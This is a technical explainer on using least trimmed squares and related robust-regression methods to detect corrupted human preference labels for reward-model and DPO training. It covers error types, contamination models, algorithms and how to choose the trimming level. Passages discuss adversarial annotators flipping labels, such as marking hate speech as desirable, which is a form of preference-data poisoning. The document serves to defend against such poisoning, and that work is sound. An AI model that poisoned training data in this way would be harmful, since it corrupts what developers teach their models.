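# Least trimmed squares as a filter for corrupted preference labels when the share of bad labels is unknown

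## Preference labels, their errors and the idea of trimming

Least trimmed squares (LTS), which dates from the 1980s, is a method of fitting a regression to data that contain some bad observations. It searches for the group of observations that a single model fits best and leaves the rest out of the fit. LTS could also be applied to the human judgments that developers use to train language models, since a fair number of those judgments are wrong. The observations it leaves out would be candidates for deletion or a second look. However, the user has to specify how many observations to keep. When the number of bad labels is unknown, the user must choose how many to keep, estimate it or use a method that doesn't require it.

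### From judgments to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour with human feedback. Annotators read responses and record their judgments as ratings or preference comparisons. In a rating, the annotator gives a single response a number, for instance 0 to 4 for helpfulness. In a preference comparison, the annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and labels the one they prefer. Developers can use either kind of data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

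When the labels are ratings, training a reward model is plain regression. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a number for each prompt and response, with training that reduces the average discrepancy, often the squared error, between the predictions and the recorded ratings.

Comparisons need one more step, because the annotator never states a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores. That difference is the margin, d = r(A) − r(B), and the probability is

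P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The margin is 2, and the probability that the label favors A is 0.88. That probability is 0.55 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.993 at a margin of 5. A label that contradicts the scores is therefore not necessarily an error. Under the model, about 12 of every 100 labels contradict the scores at a margin of 2, and about 45 do at a margin of 0.2. Contradictions are rare enough to look suspicious by themselves only at large margins.

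Developers train a reward model on comparisons by choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable under this formula. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the identity behind DPO, which is that a response's score equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. π is the probability that the language model in training assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. The prompt term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so DPO also has a margin for every comparison.

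### Four kinds of "wrong" label

A label flip is a comparison whose recorded preference is the opposite of the one the annotator would give without error or tampering. Many disputed labels are not flips, and they need different remedies.

Some flips are random slips, and Pan and colleagues mention fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise as causes. Slips are more common when the two responses are close in quality, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had said "slightly". Bukharin and colleagues simulate this pattern by dividing the margin by a "temperature"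 before applying the formula. At temperature 3, a comparison with a margin of 2 gets the unexpected label about 34% of the time instead of 12%.

Other errors depend on a feature of the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, found likely cases in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. Their audit found invented citations and wrong calendar dates in responses with the top helpfulness rating, and they suggest that raters had rewarded polish. These errors do not cancel out as the dataset grows. They also agree with one another, which makes them harder to catch with a filter that looks for labels out of line with the rest.

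Annotators may also flip labels deliberately. Bukharin and colleagues give the example of malicious annotators who mark hate speech as desirable in data for a content-moderation system. Such an adversary can usually flip only a limited number of labels but can choose which ones.

Annotators can also disagree honestly, which is not corruption. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers read 100 randomly sampled disagreements from each of two datasets and sorted them by cause. People differed over an answer's length and organisation, matters of taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. Written criteria do not remove such disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave a small group of PhD students explicit criteria for every comparison and still dropped 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree on a preferred output.

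Length appears on both lists, as a bias and as a taste, and a single label is not enough to tell which one influenced the annotator. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. This distinction helps only if the dataset records which annotator gave each label.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no preference to report and answer because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot or interpret "helpful" differently, for example as "informative" or as "emotionally supportive". These responses are hard to call flipped labels, because there may be no true label to reverse. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness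 changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering preference data can therefore change whose values the model learns, even when the aim is only to clean the data.

### Two models of contamination

Write ε for the contamination fraction, the share of observations that are corrupted. Two standard models give ε a precise meaning.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, state Huber's 1964 mixture model for preference labels. Each label independently comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary bad one with probability ε. At a margin of 2, a clean label favours A with probability 0.88. If ε is 0.1 and the bad source always picks B, the probability that a label favours A falls to 0.79. The bad source supplies 10% of the labels but reverses only 8.8% of all labels, because the other 1.2% would have favoured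 B anyway.

In the second model, an adversary sees the whole dataset and alters up to a fixed number m of the n observations in any way. Bukharin and colleagues use a version for comparisons, in which at most s of the margins receive an arbitrary shift and no probability distribution determines which ones.

The difference is large in practice. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with a contamination fraction of 1%, 100 labels are bad. If 150 of the comparisons concern one medical topic, that topic receives one or two bad labels under Huber's model. An adversary can put all 100 there and corrupt two thirds of the topic's labels without raising the overall fraction above 1%.

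Huber's model corrupts every comparison with the same probability, so it does not fit errors tied to length or fluency well. Pan and colleagues let the error probability vary with the example. The adversarial model also covers such errors because it allows any pattern within the budget, but its worst-case guarantees tend to be pessimistic when errors come from ordinary carelessness.

### What one bad point does to least squares

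The residual of an observation is its observed value minus the value the fitted model predicts. Ordinary least squares chooses the model that minimises the sum of all the squared residuals. Squaring makes large residuals count far more than small ones, so reducing one large residual can lower the sum even if the model becomes much less accurate on other observations.

Leroy and Rousseeuw, in *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression*, use the numbers 21, 23, 25, 26, 26 and 299 to show how one outlier can distort a least squares fit. Fitting a single constant by least squares gives the mean, 70, which is far from all six numbers. The mean grows without limit as the outlier increases.

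In a regression with inputs, an observation can distort the fit through its inputs as well as its response value. Leverage is the pull an observation has on the fit because its inputs are unusual. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) measures it by the distance between an observation's inputs and the centre of the other observations' inputs. In preference data, a 3,000-word answer in a collection where most run to 200 words would have high leverage in a model that uses length. High leverage is not necessarily harmful. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) distinguishes good leverage points, which follow the trend of the majority, from bad ones, which do not.

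Bad leverage points can also have small residuals, which makes them hard to detect. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) generated 30 good points from the line y = x + 2, plus a little noise, with x between 1 and 4. He then added a cluster of 20 bad points around x = 7, y = 2. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 and an intercept of 5.62, so even the sign of the slope was wrong. The centre of the bad cluster has a residual of only about −0.3 from that fitted line, while good points at the two ends of the true line miss by more than 2. Deleting the points with the largest residuals would therefore have removed good data and kept the cluster. Minimising the median squared residual instead of the sum gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, close to the true values.

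Cleaning labels by training on all of them and then deleting those that fit worst can fail badly, because the residuals have to come from a fit that the bad labels have not already distorted.

The breakdown point measures this resistance as the smallest share of corrupted observations that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far away. For least squares it is 1/n, so one bad observation is enough. Minimizing absolute rather than squared residuals protects against extreme outcomes but not extreme inputs, and the breakdown point stays at 1/n, as *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) notes. No method can usefully exceed 50%, because beyond that the bad observations are the majority and nothing in the data identifies the good ones.

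### Least trimmed squares

Rousseeuw's 1984 paper also contains the estimator at issue here. For any candidate model, square the n residuals and sort them from smallest to largest, r²(1) ≤ r²(2) ≤ … ≤ r²(n). LTS picks the model that minimises

r²(1) + r²(2) + … + r²(h),

the sum of the h smallest. The number h is the kept count, and the discarded share, (n − h)/n, is the trimming level. With h = n the formula is ordinary least squares again. An equivalent description is to try every group of h observations, fit least squares to each, and keep the group with the smallest total. The number of groups is astronomical for any real dataset, so practical algorithms take shortcuts.

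The six numbers above show what h does:

| Kept count h | Observations kept | LTS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | all six | 70 |
| 5 | all but 299 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 23, 25, 26, 26 | 25 |

Setting h one step too high gives a nonsensical answer, while setting it one step too low does little harm here but discards 21, which there was no reason to doubt. When LTS is used as a filter, discarding a good point like this means flagging a clean label as bad.

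The breakdown point of LTS is highest when h is slightly above n/2, where it comes close to the 50% ceiling. With 1,000 observations and 10 coefficients, the maximum is 49.6%. Larger values of h use more of the data but tolerate fewer outliers. A typical choice is h = 0.75n, according to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), which lets the fit withstand up to 25% of outlying cases.

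These breakdown-point guarantees only rule out estimates that run off to infinity. A rating on a 0-to-4 scale cannot be as extreme as the 299, and a preference label can only be flipped, so a model of human preferences is more likely to end up moderately wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Rousseeuw treated a high breakdown point as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

Trimming also depends on bad labels fitting badly, and there is some evidence that they do in preference data. Song and colleagues followed one full pass of DPO training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,800 training comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. At step 100, comparisons that an AI arbitrator had judged mislabelled had nearly the same loss (the penalty for a poorly predicted label) as clean ones. By step 1,200, the average loss was 0.955 for the mislabelled comparisons and 0.543 for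 the clean ones, where giving every label a 50% probability would score 0.693. The bad labels separated only after the model had learned something from the rest. Another AI model could recognise these errors, so they are probably easier to detect than average.

### How many labels are wrong?

If we knew the share of bad labels, we could calculate h from it. The table gives the best recent figures and the share of labels to keep that each would imply if taken at face value.

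| Data | Basis of the estimate | Share in doubt | Implied h/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training labels | AI arbitrator on 1,490 random records (Song and colleagues) | 14.9% | 0.85 |
| HH-RLHF, test labels | AI arbitrator on random records (Song and colleagues) | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| HH-RLHF | software flags (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% | 0.61 |
| SHP | software flags (Pan and colleagues) | 47.8% | 0.52 |
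| HelpSteer | software flags (Pan and colleagues) | 3.6% | 0.96 |

The estimates are expected to vary across datasets, but it is more of a problem that two methods applied to the same collection, HH-RLHF, differ by a factor of more than two. Part of this gap is probably due to a difference in units. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training comparisons, which suggests that they scored each response separately. A decent response that lost to a better one can then look mislabelled. The software they used, Cleanlab, flags labels that may be wrong, and nobody checked the flags by hand.

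The lower figures from Song and colleagues look more credible, but they too involve no new human labels. The researchers had three AI models from different companies judge the audited pairs in the test set, and all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

The repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provide a rough cross-check from human data. If people slip independently at rate e in each session, the two sessions agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 68% implies a slip rate of 20%. This estimate comes from only ten people and 75 comparisons, and it counts every change of mind as a slip, so the true rate of outright error could well be lower.

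About 15% to 20% is a defensible working estimate of the share of bad labels in human comparisons like those in HH-RLHF, but it is too imprecise to determine h. The usual choice, h = 0.75n, trims 25% of the labels, which is enough for 20% contamination but far too little if the 39% figure is right. If only 5% of the labels were bad, the same setting would discard good labels amounting to at least a fifth of the dataset.

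## Computing a least trimmed squares fit

For a chosen h, the number of observations to keep, computing an LTS fit means finding the h observations that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. With 100 observations and h = 75, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ possible groups, too many to check, so programs start from a guess and improve it. The result can depend on the starting guess, and some criticisms of LTS apply to this search rather than to the estimator itself.

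### The refitting step

Rousseeuw and Van Driessen (2006), in *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets*, built their algorithm around a simple step, the concentration step. It takes any current model and improves it as follows:

1. Compute the squared residual of every observation.
2. Keep the h observations with the smallest values.
3. Fit ordinary least squares to those h observations and make that the current model.

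The program repeats this until the kept group stops changing. (The same idea works for other models, including logistic regression for comparisons.)

The objective, which is the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, never rises. Write Q(b) for the objective at model b, H for the group that b keeps, and b′ for the least squares fit to H. Then:

- Q(b) = Σ r²(b) over H ≥ Σ r²(b′) over H, because b′ is the best possible fit to H.
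- Σ r²(b′) over H ≥ Q(b′), because Q(b′) adds up the h smallest squared residuals under b′, and H is just one group of size h.

There are only finitely many groups, so the process has to stop somewhere.

As an example, we fit a line through the origin to five points with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y = 1.1, 1.9, 3.0, 4.1, −5. The first four points lie close to y = x and the fifth is far off. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 5.3/55 = 0.096, which fits none of the points well. With h = 4, the first step drops the fifth point because its residual of −5.48 is the largest in absolute value. The refitted slope is 30.3/30 = 1.01, and the next step keeps the same four points.

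With h = 3, the process stops at a slope slightly different from the best one. The nearly flat starting line passes closest to the points near the origin, so the first step keeps points 1, 2 and 3. The new slope is 0.993 and the objective is 0.0193. Point 4 misses this line by 0.129, a little more than the worst of the kept points (0.107), so the process stops. Points 1, 3 and 4 give a slope of 1.019 and an objective of 0.0104, the lowest of any three.

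### Why one start is not enough

Zuo (2023), in *Asymptotics for the least trimmed squares estimator*, explains that for a fixed group of h observations, the sum of squared residuals is a smooth bowl with one lowest point. The LTS objective joins pieces of many such bowls, one for each group, and is in general not convex. Refitting steps go to the bottom of whichever bowl they land in. The five points above are a counterexample to an earlier paper of Zuo's, *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator*, which treated the whole objective as convex. If it were convex, a single start would be enough.

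They also show how much the starting line can matter. A line through point 4 alone has slope 1.025, and one step from there reaches the best group. A line through point 2 alone leads back to points 1, 2 and 3. A line through the bad point has slope −1, and from there the process keeps points 1, 2 and 5 and stops at a slope of −0.67, where the objective is 16.35, more than a thousand times the minimum.

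The remedy is to start many times from small random subsets. If the model has p coefficients, p observations are normally just enough to determine it, and a small subset is more likely than a large one to contain no bad points. *A practical approximation algorithm for the LTS estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2016) gives the chance of an entirely clean start as roughly the clean share raised to the power p. The table uses this approximation to show how many starts are needed for a 99% chance that at least one is clean.

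| Coefficients p | 80% of observations clean | 60% clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 57 |
| 20 | 398 | about 126,000 |
| 50 | about 323,000 | about 570 billion |

These counts are only a guide. Refitting can correct a start that contains a bad point, which makes the counts too high. But a clean start can be useless if its points lie so close together that they barely determine the slope. Mount and colleagues allow for this in a theorem that doesn't account for refitting. With 80% clean data and five coefficients, the theorem requires about 1,800 starts instead of 12, and it guarantees only an objective within some factor of the best one. The factor depends on how well spread the inputs are.

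*A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes random subsampling as unfeasible when the number of features, p, is large, even though the concentration step considerably improves it. A filter that relies on random starts therefore needs a model with few features.

FAST-LTS, the algorithm from Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's 2006 paper, saves time by taking only a few refitting steps from each random start, then refining only the handful of results with the lowest objectives until they stop changing. Each step takes time proportional to n. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen report that the algorithm typically finds the exact LTS fit for small datasets and is more accurate than earlier algorithms on larger ones.

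It comes with no guarantee, though. Mount and colleagues also warn that an objective close to the minimum doesn't imply coefficients close to the best ones. For a filter, which observations are discarded matters even more than the coefficients. In the example, the slopes 0.993 and 1.019 are practically the same, but one run discards point 4 and the other discards point 2. Rerunning the search with new random starts would reveal this kind of instability with little extra computation.

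### How much contamination the fit tolerates

The breakdown point of LTS is (n − h + 1)/n if every set of p clean observations determines the coefficients uniquely and h is at least (n + p)/2. With 1,000 observations, 10 coefficients and h = 750, the breakdown point is 251/1,000, so the fit withstands 250 bad observations wherever an adversary puts them.

With 250 bad observations, 750 clean ones remain, and some model fits those 750 with a moderate total error. The LTS fit must have a total error at least as low on the 750 observations it keeps. At most 250 of these are bad, so at least 500 are clean, and they keep the coefficients bounded. With 251 bad observations, every group of 750 contains at least one, and a single bad observation can move a least squares fit arbitrarily far.

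Lowering h raises the tolerance until the kept group might contain fewer than p clean observations. Here that limit is h = 505, where the tolerance reaches the 49.6% maximum mentioned earlier.

The exact minimum has this protection, but a fit that doesn't reach the minimum may not, as Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) point out in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*. If the last y value in the example changes from −5 to −5,000, the LTS slope for h = 3 is still 1.019, but the run that started from the bad point now stops at a slope of −833.

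### Precision and the reweighting step

A low h makes the estimate much less precise when the data are mostly good. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by efficiency, which is the variance of the least squares estimate divided by the variance of the LTS estimate, on clean data with normal errors. In large samples the efficiency of LTS is a − 2qφ(q), where a = h/n, φ is the standard normal density, and q is the value for which a standard normal variable falls between −q and q with probability a.

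| h/n | Bad share tolerated | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 50% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 72% |

Zuo and Zuo (2023), in *Computation of least squares trimmed regression*, quote published values of 7% and 8% for the efficiency of LTS relative to least squares at the lowest h, which keeps half the data. At 7%, LTS needs about 14 times as many observations as least squares for the same precision. The efficiency is well below 50% because LTS keeps the half that fits best, and many different halves fit almost equally well, so a little noise is enough to change which half it keeps.

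A second stage recovers much of the loss. It first estimates s, the typical size of a clean residual, by multiplying the root mean square of the kept residuals by a correction factor (1.65 for h = 0.75n under normal errors). The correction is needed because the kept residuals are the smallest ones, so their root mean square is too low. The second stage then flags every observation whose residual exceeds a cutoff, commonly 2.5s, and fits ordinary least squares to the rest. *The Multivariate Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* (Agullo, Croux and Van Aelst, 2002) uses a one-step version of this reweighting to raise the efficiency of LTS when each observation has several response values.

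In the five-point example with h = 3, the cutoff is about 0.43 after the run that kept points 1, 2 and 3, and about 0.32 after the run that found the best group. Each run had discarded one good point with a residual of less than 0.14, so reweighting restores it, and both runs end with the same four points and a slope of 1.01. Reweighting works only if the initial fit is reasonable. In the run stuck at −0.67, the residuals are so large that the cutoff is about 12.6, so all five points return and the result is the ordinary least squares slope of 0.096.

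The second stage may matter more than the first for a label filter. Raw LTS always discards n − h observations, so at h = 0.75n its swamping rate (the share of clean labels flagged by mistake) is 25% on clean data. The 2.5s rule would flag about 1.2% if the errors were normal. Ratings on a five-point scale don't have normal errors, so the actual figure will differ, but the number of flags will depend on the data rather than being fixed in advance.

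Users need to know whether a program reports the raw or the reweighted fit. PhysioNet's *ltsregres*, whose default h is about 0.75n, returns both separately. The standard LTS function in R, ltsReg, reports the reweighted coefficients by default. Zuo and Zuo used ltsReg in their simulations, which probably explains why they measured efficiencies of 45% to 67% for LTS when the theoretical value is 7%. They nevertheless described the lowest of their measurements as consistent with that value.

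### Leverage in the star-cluster data

Least squares can fail to reveal high-leverage points in real data, as it did with Rousseeuw's simulated cluster. A standard test dataset in robust statistics contains the log surface temperature and log light intensity of 47 stars in the cluster CYG OB1. In the main trend, hotter stars are brighter, but four giant stars are cool and very bright. These four have high leverage because hardly any other star in the data is as cool.

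Ordinary least squares gives a slope of −0.41, which wrongly implies that hotter stars are dimmer. The giants pull the line towards them, so their absolute residuals are only 0.38 to 0.94, while three ordinary stars have absolute residuals of 1.10, 1.09 and 0.87. Deleting the four stars with the largest absolute residuals would remove those three and only one giant, and the slope for the remaining stars would still be negative, at −0.34.

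A reweighted LTS fit gives a slope of 3.05. It leaves out the four giants, whose residuals are between 3.6 and 4.2, and two other stars with residuals of 1.5 and 1.1. The three ordinary stars that fit worst under least squares are all within 0.5 of the new line.

The giants were measured correctly, but they are a different kind of star and follow a different relationship. LTS can separate a minority from the main trend, but it cannot tell whether that minority consists of errors or legitimate exceptions. In preference data, it could likewise separate out annotators with unusual but sincere tastes.

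### Finding the exact minimum

The LTS problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data. If the number of coefficients is fixed, polynomial time is possible. Mount and colleagues cite an exact algorithm of their own whose running time grows as n^(p+1), where n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients. For 1,000 observations and 10 coefficients, that is on the order of 10³³ steps, so the algorithm is of little practical use. In the same paper, they describe Adaptive-LTS, which finds a fit within a chosen tolerance of the best one if the user can supply upper and lower limits for the slopes.

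Meng and colleagues have made exact solutions practical for some larger datasets. They solve a variant that charges a fixed penalty for each discarded observation instead of fixing h, and they add a ridge term, which discourages large coefficients. Their branch-and-bound method takes one observation at a time and splits the search into three branches, in which the observation is kept, discarded for lying too far above the prediction, or discarded for lying too far below it. Each choice narrows the range of possible coefficients. The solver calculates the lowest objective the branch could still reach and abandons the branch if it has already found a fit with a lower one. It also drops branches whose choices contradict each other.

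With 5,000 observations and 20 features, the solver came within 1% of the optimum in about 49 seconds on average. With 50 features, it took 12 and a half minutes. Earlier exact methods of this type had trouble with more than about 100 observations.

Those datasets contained 10 outliers each, or 0.2% of the observations. In tests with 2,000 observations, the solver slowed down once there were more than 15 outliers, and it often failed to finish within an hour when the data were noisier. It also ran out of time on all six of the larger real datasets, which had between 323 and 3,848 observations. A set of 5,000 preference labels with 15% wrong would contain 750 bad labels, so exact solvers seem far from able to handle it.

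Meng and colleagues also compared exact solutions with those from a refitting heuristic on 13 real datasets. The exact solution was better in more than half the cases. The heuristic's objective was over 1% too high in more than a tenth of the cases, and about 30% too high in the worst. However, the heuristic started only once, from a fit to all the data, just like the run above that stopped at 0.0193. The comparison is a good reason not to use a single start, but it provides little evidence about FAST-LTS with hundreds of starts.

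### Zuo's criticisms

The statistician Yijun Zuo has been the most persistent critic of LTS in recent years. In *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression*, Zuo and Zuo (2025) argue that LTS can be as sensitive to outliers as least squares. They attribute this to its use of ranks, because LTS discards the n − h largest squared residuals regardless of their actual size.

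One of their examples has seven points: (5, −0.5), (5.5, −0.5), (4, 6), (3.5, 4), (3, 2.4), (2.5, 2) and (−2, 0.5). They regard the first two as outliers and the other five as a rising trend. With h = 5, ltsReg returned the ordinary least squares line, which is nearly flat.

That line isn't the LTS fit. Its objective is 12.41, while a least squares fit to the five supposedly clean points gives 6.04. A raw LTS fit is always a least squares fit to h points, so a line that matches the fit to all seven is more likely a reweighted fit that flagged no outliers. The example is still awkward for LTS, because neither line gives the true minimum. Dropping (4, 6) and (−2, 0.5) leaves five points near a falling line, with an objective of 5.97, and those five include both supposed outliers. But a rising and a falling line each fit five of the seven points almost equally well, so there is little basis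 in the data for deciding which points are the outliers.

The simulations in their 2023 paper are harder to dismiss. They used 100 observations and 10 coefficients, with all the bad points moved to one distant position. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients.

| Bad share | Least squares | LTS | Depth trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.84 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 4.69 | 42.1 | 0.26 |

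At 30% contamination, LTS did much worse than least squares, although its breakdown point was close to 50%. This is possible because the breakdown point only rules out unlimited error. A model that passes through the position shared by the bad points fits 30 observations perfectly, so it needs to fit only 25 others well to reach ltsReg's default h of 55. The simulations used ltsReg's random search, so they don't show whether the LTS criterion or the search caused the poor results. Either way, tight clusters of bad points are a problem for LTS in practice, and errors that stem from a shared bias might form such clusters in preference data.

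Zuo and Zuo propose depth trimming as an alternative. For a candidate model, the method computes the median residual and the median distance of the residuals from it. It keeps the observations whose residuals are within a set multiple of that distance, usually 3, and searches for the model with the smallest sum of squared residuals over the kept observations. In the first example, at a slope of 1.01, the residuals of the four good points are at most 1.3 median distances from the median residual, and the bad point's residual is 111 median distances from it. The method would drop only the bad point, without the user specifying how many points to drop.

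The contrast with LTS is smaller than it looks, because reweighted LTS also flags observations by distance. Zuo and Zuo's claim of "super-efficiency", meaning that depth trimming can beat least squares even on clean normal data, deserves some caution. The advantage in their 2025 simulations was at most 1.6%, and it may have helped that the true coefficients were nearly all zero, as are the coefficients their algorithm starts from. In a 2023 test where every true coefficient was 1 or −1, depth trimming had no advantage, with a variance of 1.033 compared with 1.031 for least squares.

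Depth trimming also requires the user to choose a cutoff. With normal errors, a cutoff of 3 discards about 4% of clean observations, which may be too many or too few.

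## Deciding how much to trim when the share of bad labels is unknown

Five procedures can set the trimming level when the share of bad labels is unknown. Each requires the user to supply or assume something else instead, such as the size of ordinary rating noise or the shape of the error distribution for good labels.

The same example illustrates most of the procedures. It has 1,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, of which 850 are good and 150 are bad. The good ratings differ from the correct model's predictions by normal errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. The bad ratings have the same scatter but are 40 points too high on average. None of the procedures uses the number of bad ratings. The figures are expected values calculated from the normal distribution, so results from a real sample would vary a little around them.

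### Keep half the data, then restore the rest

Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2021), in *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, describe a common approach called the index plot method. It fits LTS with h close to n/2, then restores observations according to the 2.5s rule from the reweighting step, where s is the estimated noise scale.

In the example, the first step keeps 500 good ratings, whose residuals have a root mean square of 3.62 points. Multiplying by 2.65, the correction factor for h = n/2 under normal errors, gives s = 9.6 and a cutoff of 24 points. This flags 147 of the 150 bad ratings and 2 of the 850 good ones. (If the bad ratings were only 20 points too high, most of them would pass.)

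The true noise is 8 points, so s is 20% too high. The factor of 2.65 is right if the kept ratings are the middle half of 1,000 good ones, but here they are the middle 59% of 850. The problem gets worse as the number of bad ratings rises:

| Bad ratings among 1,000 | Estimated s | Cutoff | Bad ratings flagged | Good ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| 150 | 9.6 | 24 | 147 | 2 |
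| 400 | 14.8 | 37 | 256 | 0 |

With 400 bad ratings, the rule misses more than a third of them, even though the first step kept only good ratings. The method therefore filters less strictly as the data get worse.

Starting from h = 750 works almost as well in the main example, flagging 145 of the 150 bad ratings. But with 400 bad ratings, a fit to 750 observations has to include at least 150 of them, so starting near n/2 is safer.

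Implementers should check the correction factor, because Berenguer-Rico and colleagues print the standard deviation of the middle half of a normal distribution as 0.615, when it is 0.378. Dividing by the correct value gives the factor of 2.65. Using 0.615 instead would lower the cutoff in the example to about 15 points and flag 56 good ratings.

### A model in which LTS is maximum likelihood

The kept residuals understate the noise and need a correction if the discarded observations are the tails of a normal distribution, but not if the discarded observations are all errors.

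Berenguer-Rico and colleagues make the second case precise. They looked for a model in which LTS is the maximum likelihood estimator, meaning that it picks the parameter values that make the data most probable. Gauss asked the same about the arithmetic mean in 1809 and arrived at the normal distribution. Their model generates the errors in two stages:

1. The h good errors come from a normal distribution.
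2. Each of the other n − h errors lies outside the range of the good ones, either above the largest or below the smallest. Its distance from that range can follow any distribution, and each observation can have a different one.

In Huber's mixture model, by contrast, a bad observation can fall among the good ones. The example nearly fits the new model, because the largest of the 850 good errors would be about 25 points and only about five of the 150 bad ratings would have smaller errors than that.

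LTS is maximum likelihood here because the outliers don't affect which split of the data is best. For any split into h good observations and n − h outliers, the likelihood is highest when each outlier's distribution, which is unrestricted, puts all its probability on the value that occurred. The outliers then contribute a factor of 1, leaving the ordinary normal likelihood of the h good observations. This is highest when their residual variance is smallest, so the best split selects the h observations with the smallest sum of squared residuals, as LTS does.

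For the simplest case, in which the model is a single constant μ, Berenguer-Rico and colleagues also proved what happens in large samples. If more than half the observations are good and h is correct, the LTS estimate has the same limiting distribution as the mean of the good observations alone:

√h · (estimate − μ)/σ → N(0, 1).

The standard deviation of the kept observations converges to σ without correction. These results need no further conditions on the outliers, and can hold even when most observations are outliers, provided the outliers are more spread out than the good observations.

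This result is much better than the usual theory gives, but it depends on the model. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues simulated samples of 1,600 and kept 80% of each. They then tested a true hypothesis about the constant, using a test that should reject it 5% of the time.

| Data | Rejections, no correction | Rejections, usual correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% outliers, well outside the good range | 5.0% | 0.0% |
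| No outliers | 39.0% | 4.9% |
| Huber mixture, 20% from a normal distribution centred two standard deviations higher | 99.8% | 94.1% |

The last row is the most worrying for preference data. A shared bias, such as favoring long answers, would push many ratings moderately in one direction, and neither version of LTS handles that.

The correction matters for a filter because it sets the cutoff. Keeping exactly the 850 good ratings gives a root mean square of 8 points, which is already correct. The usual correction for h = 0.85n would raise it to 11.1, and the 2.5s rule would then flag 141 bad ratings instead of 149.

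*Least Trimmed Squares* (Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen, 2025) extends the large-sample results to regression with inputs, again for a given h. The results allow some overlap between good and bad errors, and the good errors don't have to be normal. The paper also shows two patterns of outliers that cause trouble for LTS. In the first, 20 outliers in a sample of 100 lay just beyond the range of the good data in both input and error, and they pulled the LTS line towards them. In the second, the outliers' inputs become more extreme as the sample grows, and LTS eventually fails. The first pattern could arise in preference data if the longest answers all had modestly inflated ratings. Checking for unusual inputs before fitting is a sensible precaution against the second.

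### Estimating h from the shape of the kept residuals

We cannot choose h by maximum likelihood in this model. Each observation moved from the good group to the outliers gets its own perfectly fitting distribution, so the likelihood is always highest at the smallest h the user allows.

Berenguer-Rico and colleagues considered two remedies. One is to minimise the log of the residual variance plus a penalty of f(n) times the discarded share. In theory this finds the correct share of good observations if f(n) grows slowly enough, for instance as 2 log log n. That expression grows very slowly, from 3.9 for a thousand observations to 5.3 for a million, and in simulations some cases needed extremely large samples before the method worked.

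Their preferred remedy looks at the shape of the residuals:

1. Choose a range for h, such as 60% to 90% of n.
2. Fit LTS at each h and compute the skewness and excess kurtosis of the kept residuals. (Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and both quantities are zero for a normal distribution.)
3. Pick the h with the smallest value of

T_h = h · skewness²/6 + h · (excess kurtosis)²/24.

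T_h is large when h is too low, because the fit cuts off the tails of the good errors and makes the excess kurtosis negative. It is also large when h is too high, because bad observations make the residuals skewed or heavy-tailed. In the example, T_h is about 25 at h = 500 and about 330 at h = 1,000. For exactly the 850 good ratings, it would average about 2.

The simulations are encouraging when there is a gap between good and bad errors. With 400 observations, of which 280 or 320 were good, the chosen h averaged less than one observation too low, with a standard deviation of about 2. Without a gap, the results were erratic. With 1,600 observations, the estimate was still accurate at 20% outliers, but at 30% it averaged 93 too high, with a standard deviation of 143. Berenguer-Rico and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. They argue that the method finds the right share in large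 enough samples but leave the formal proof for later.

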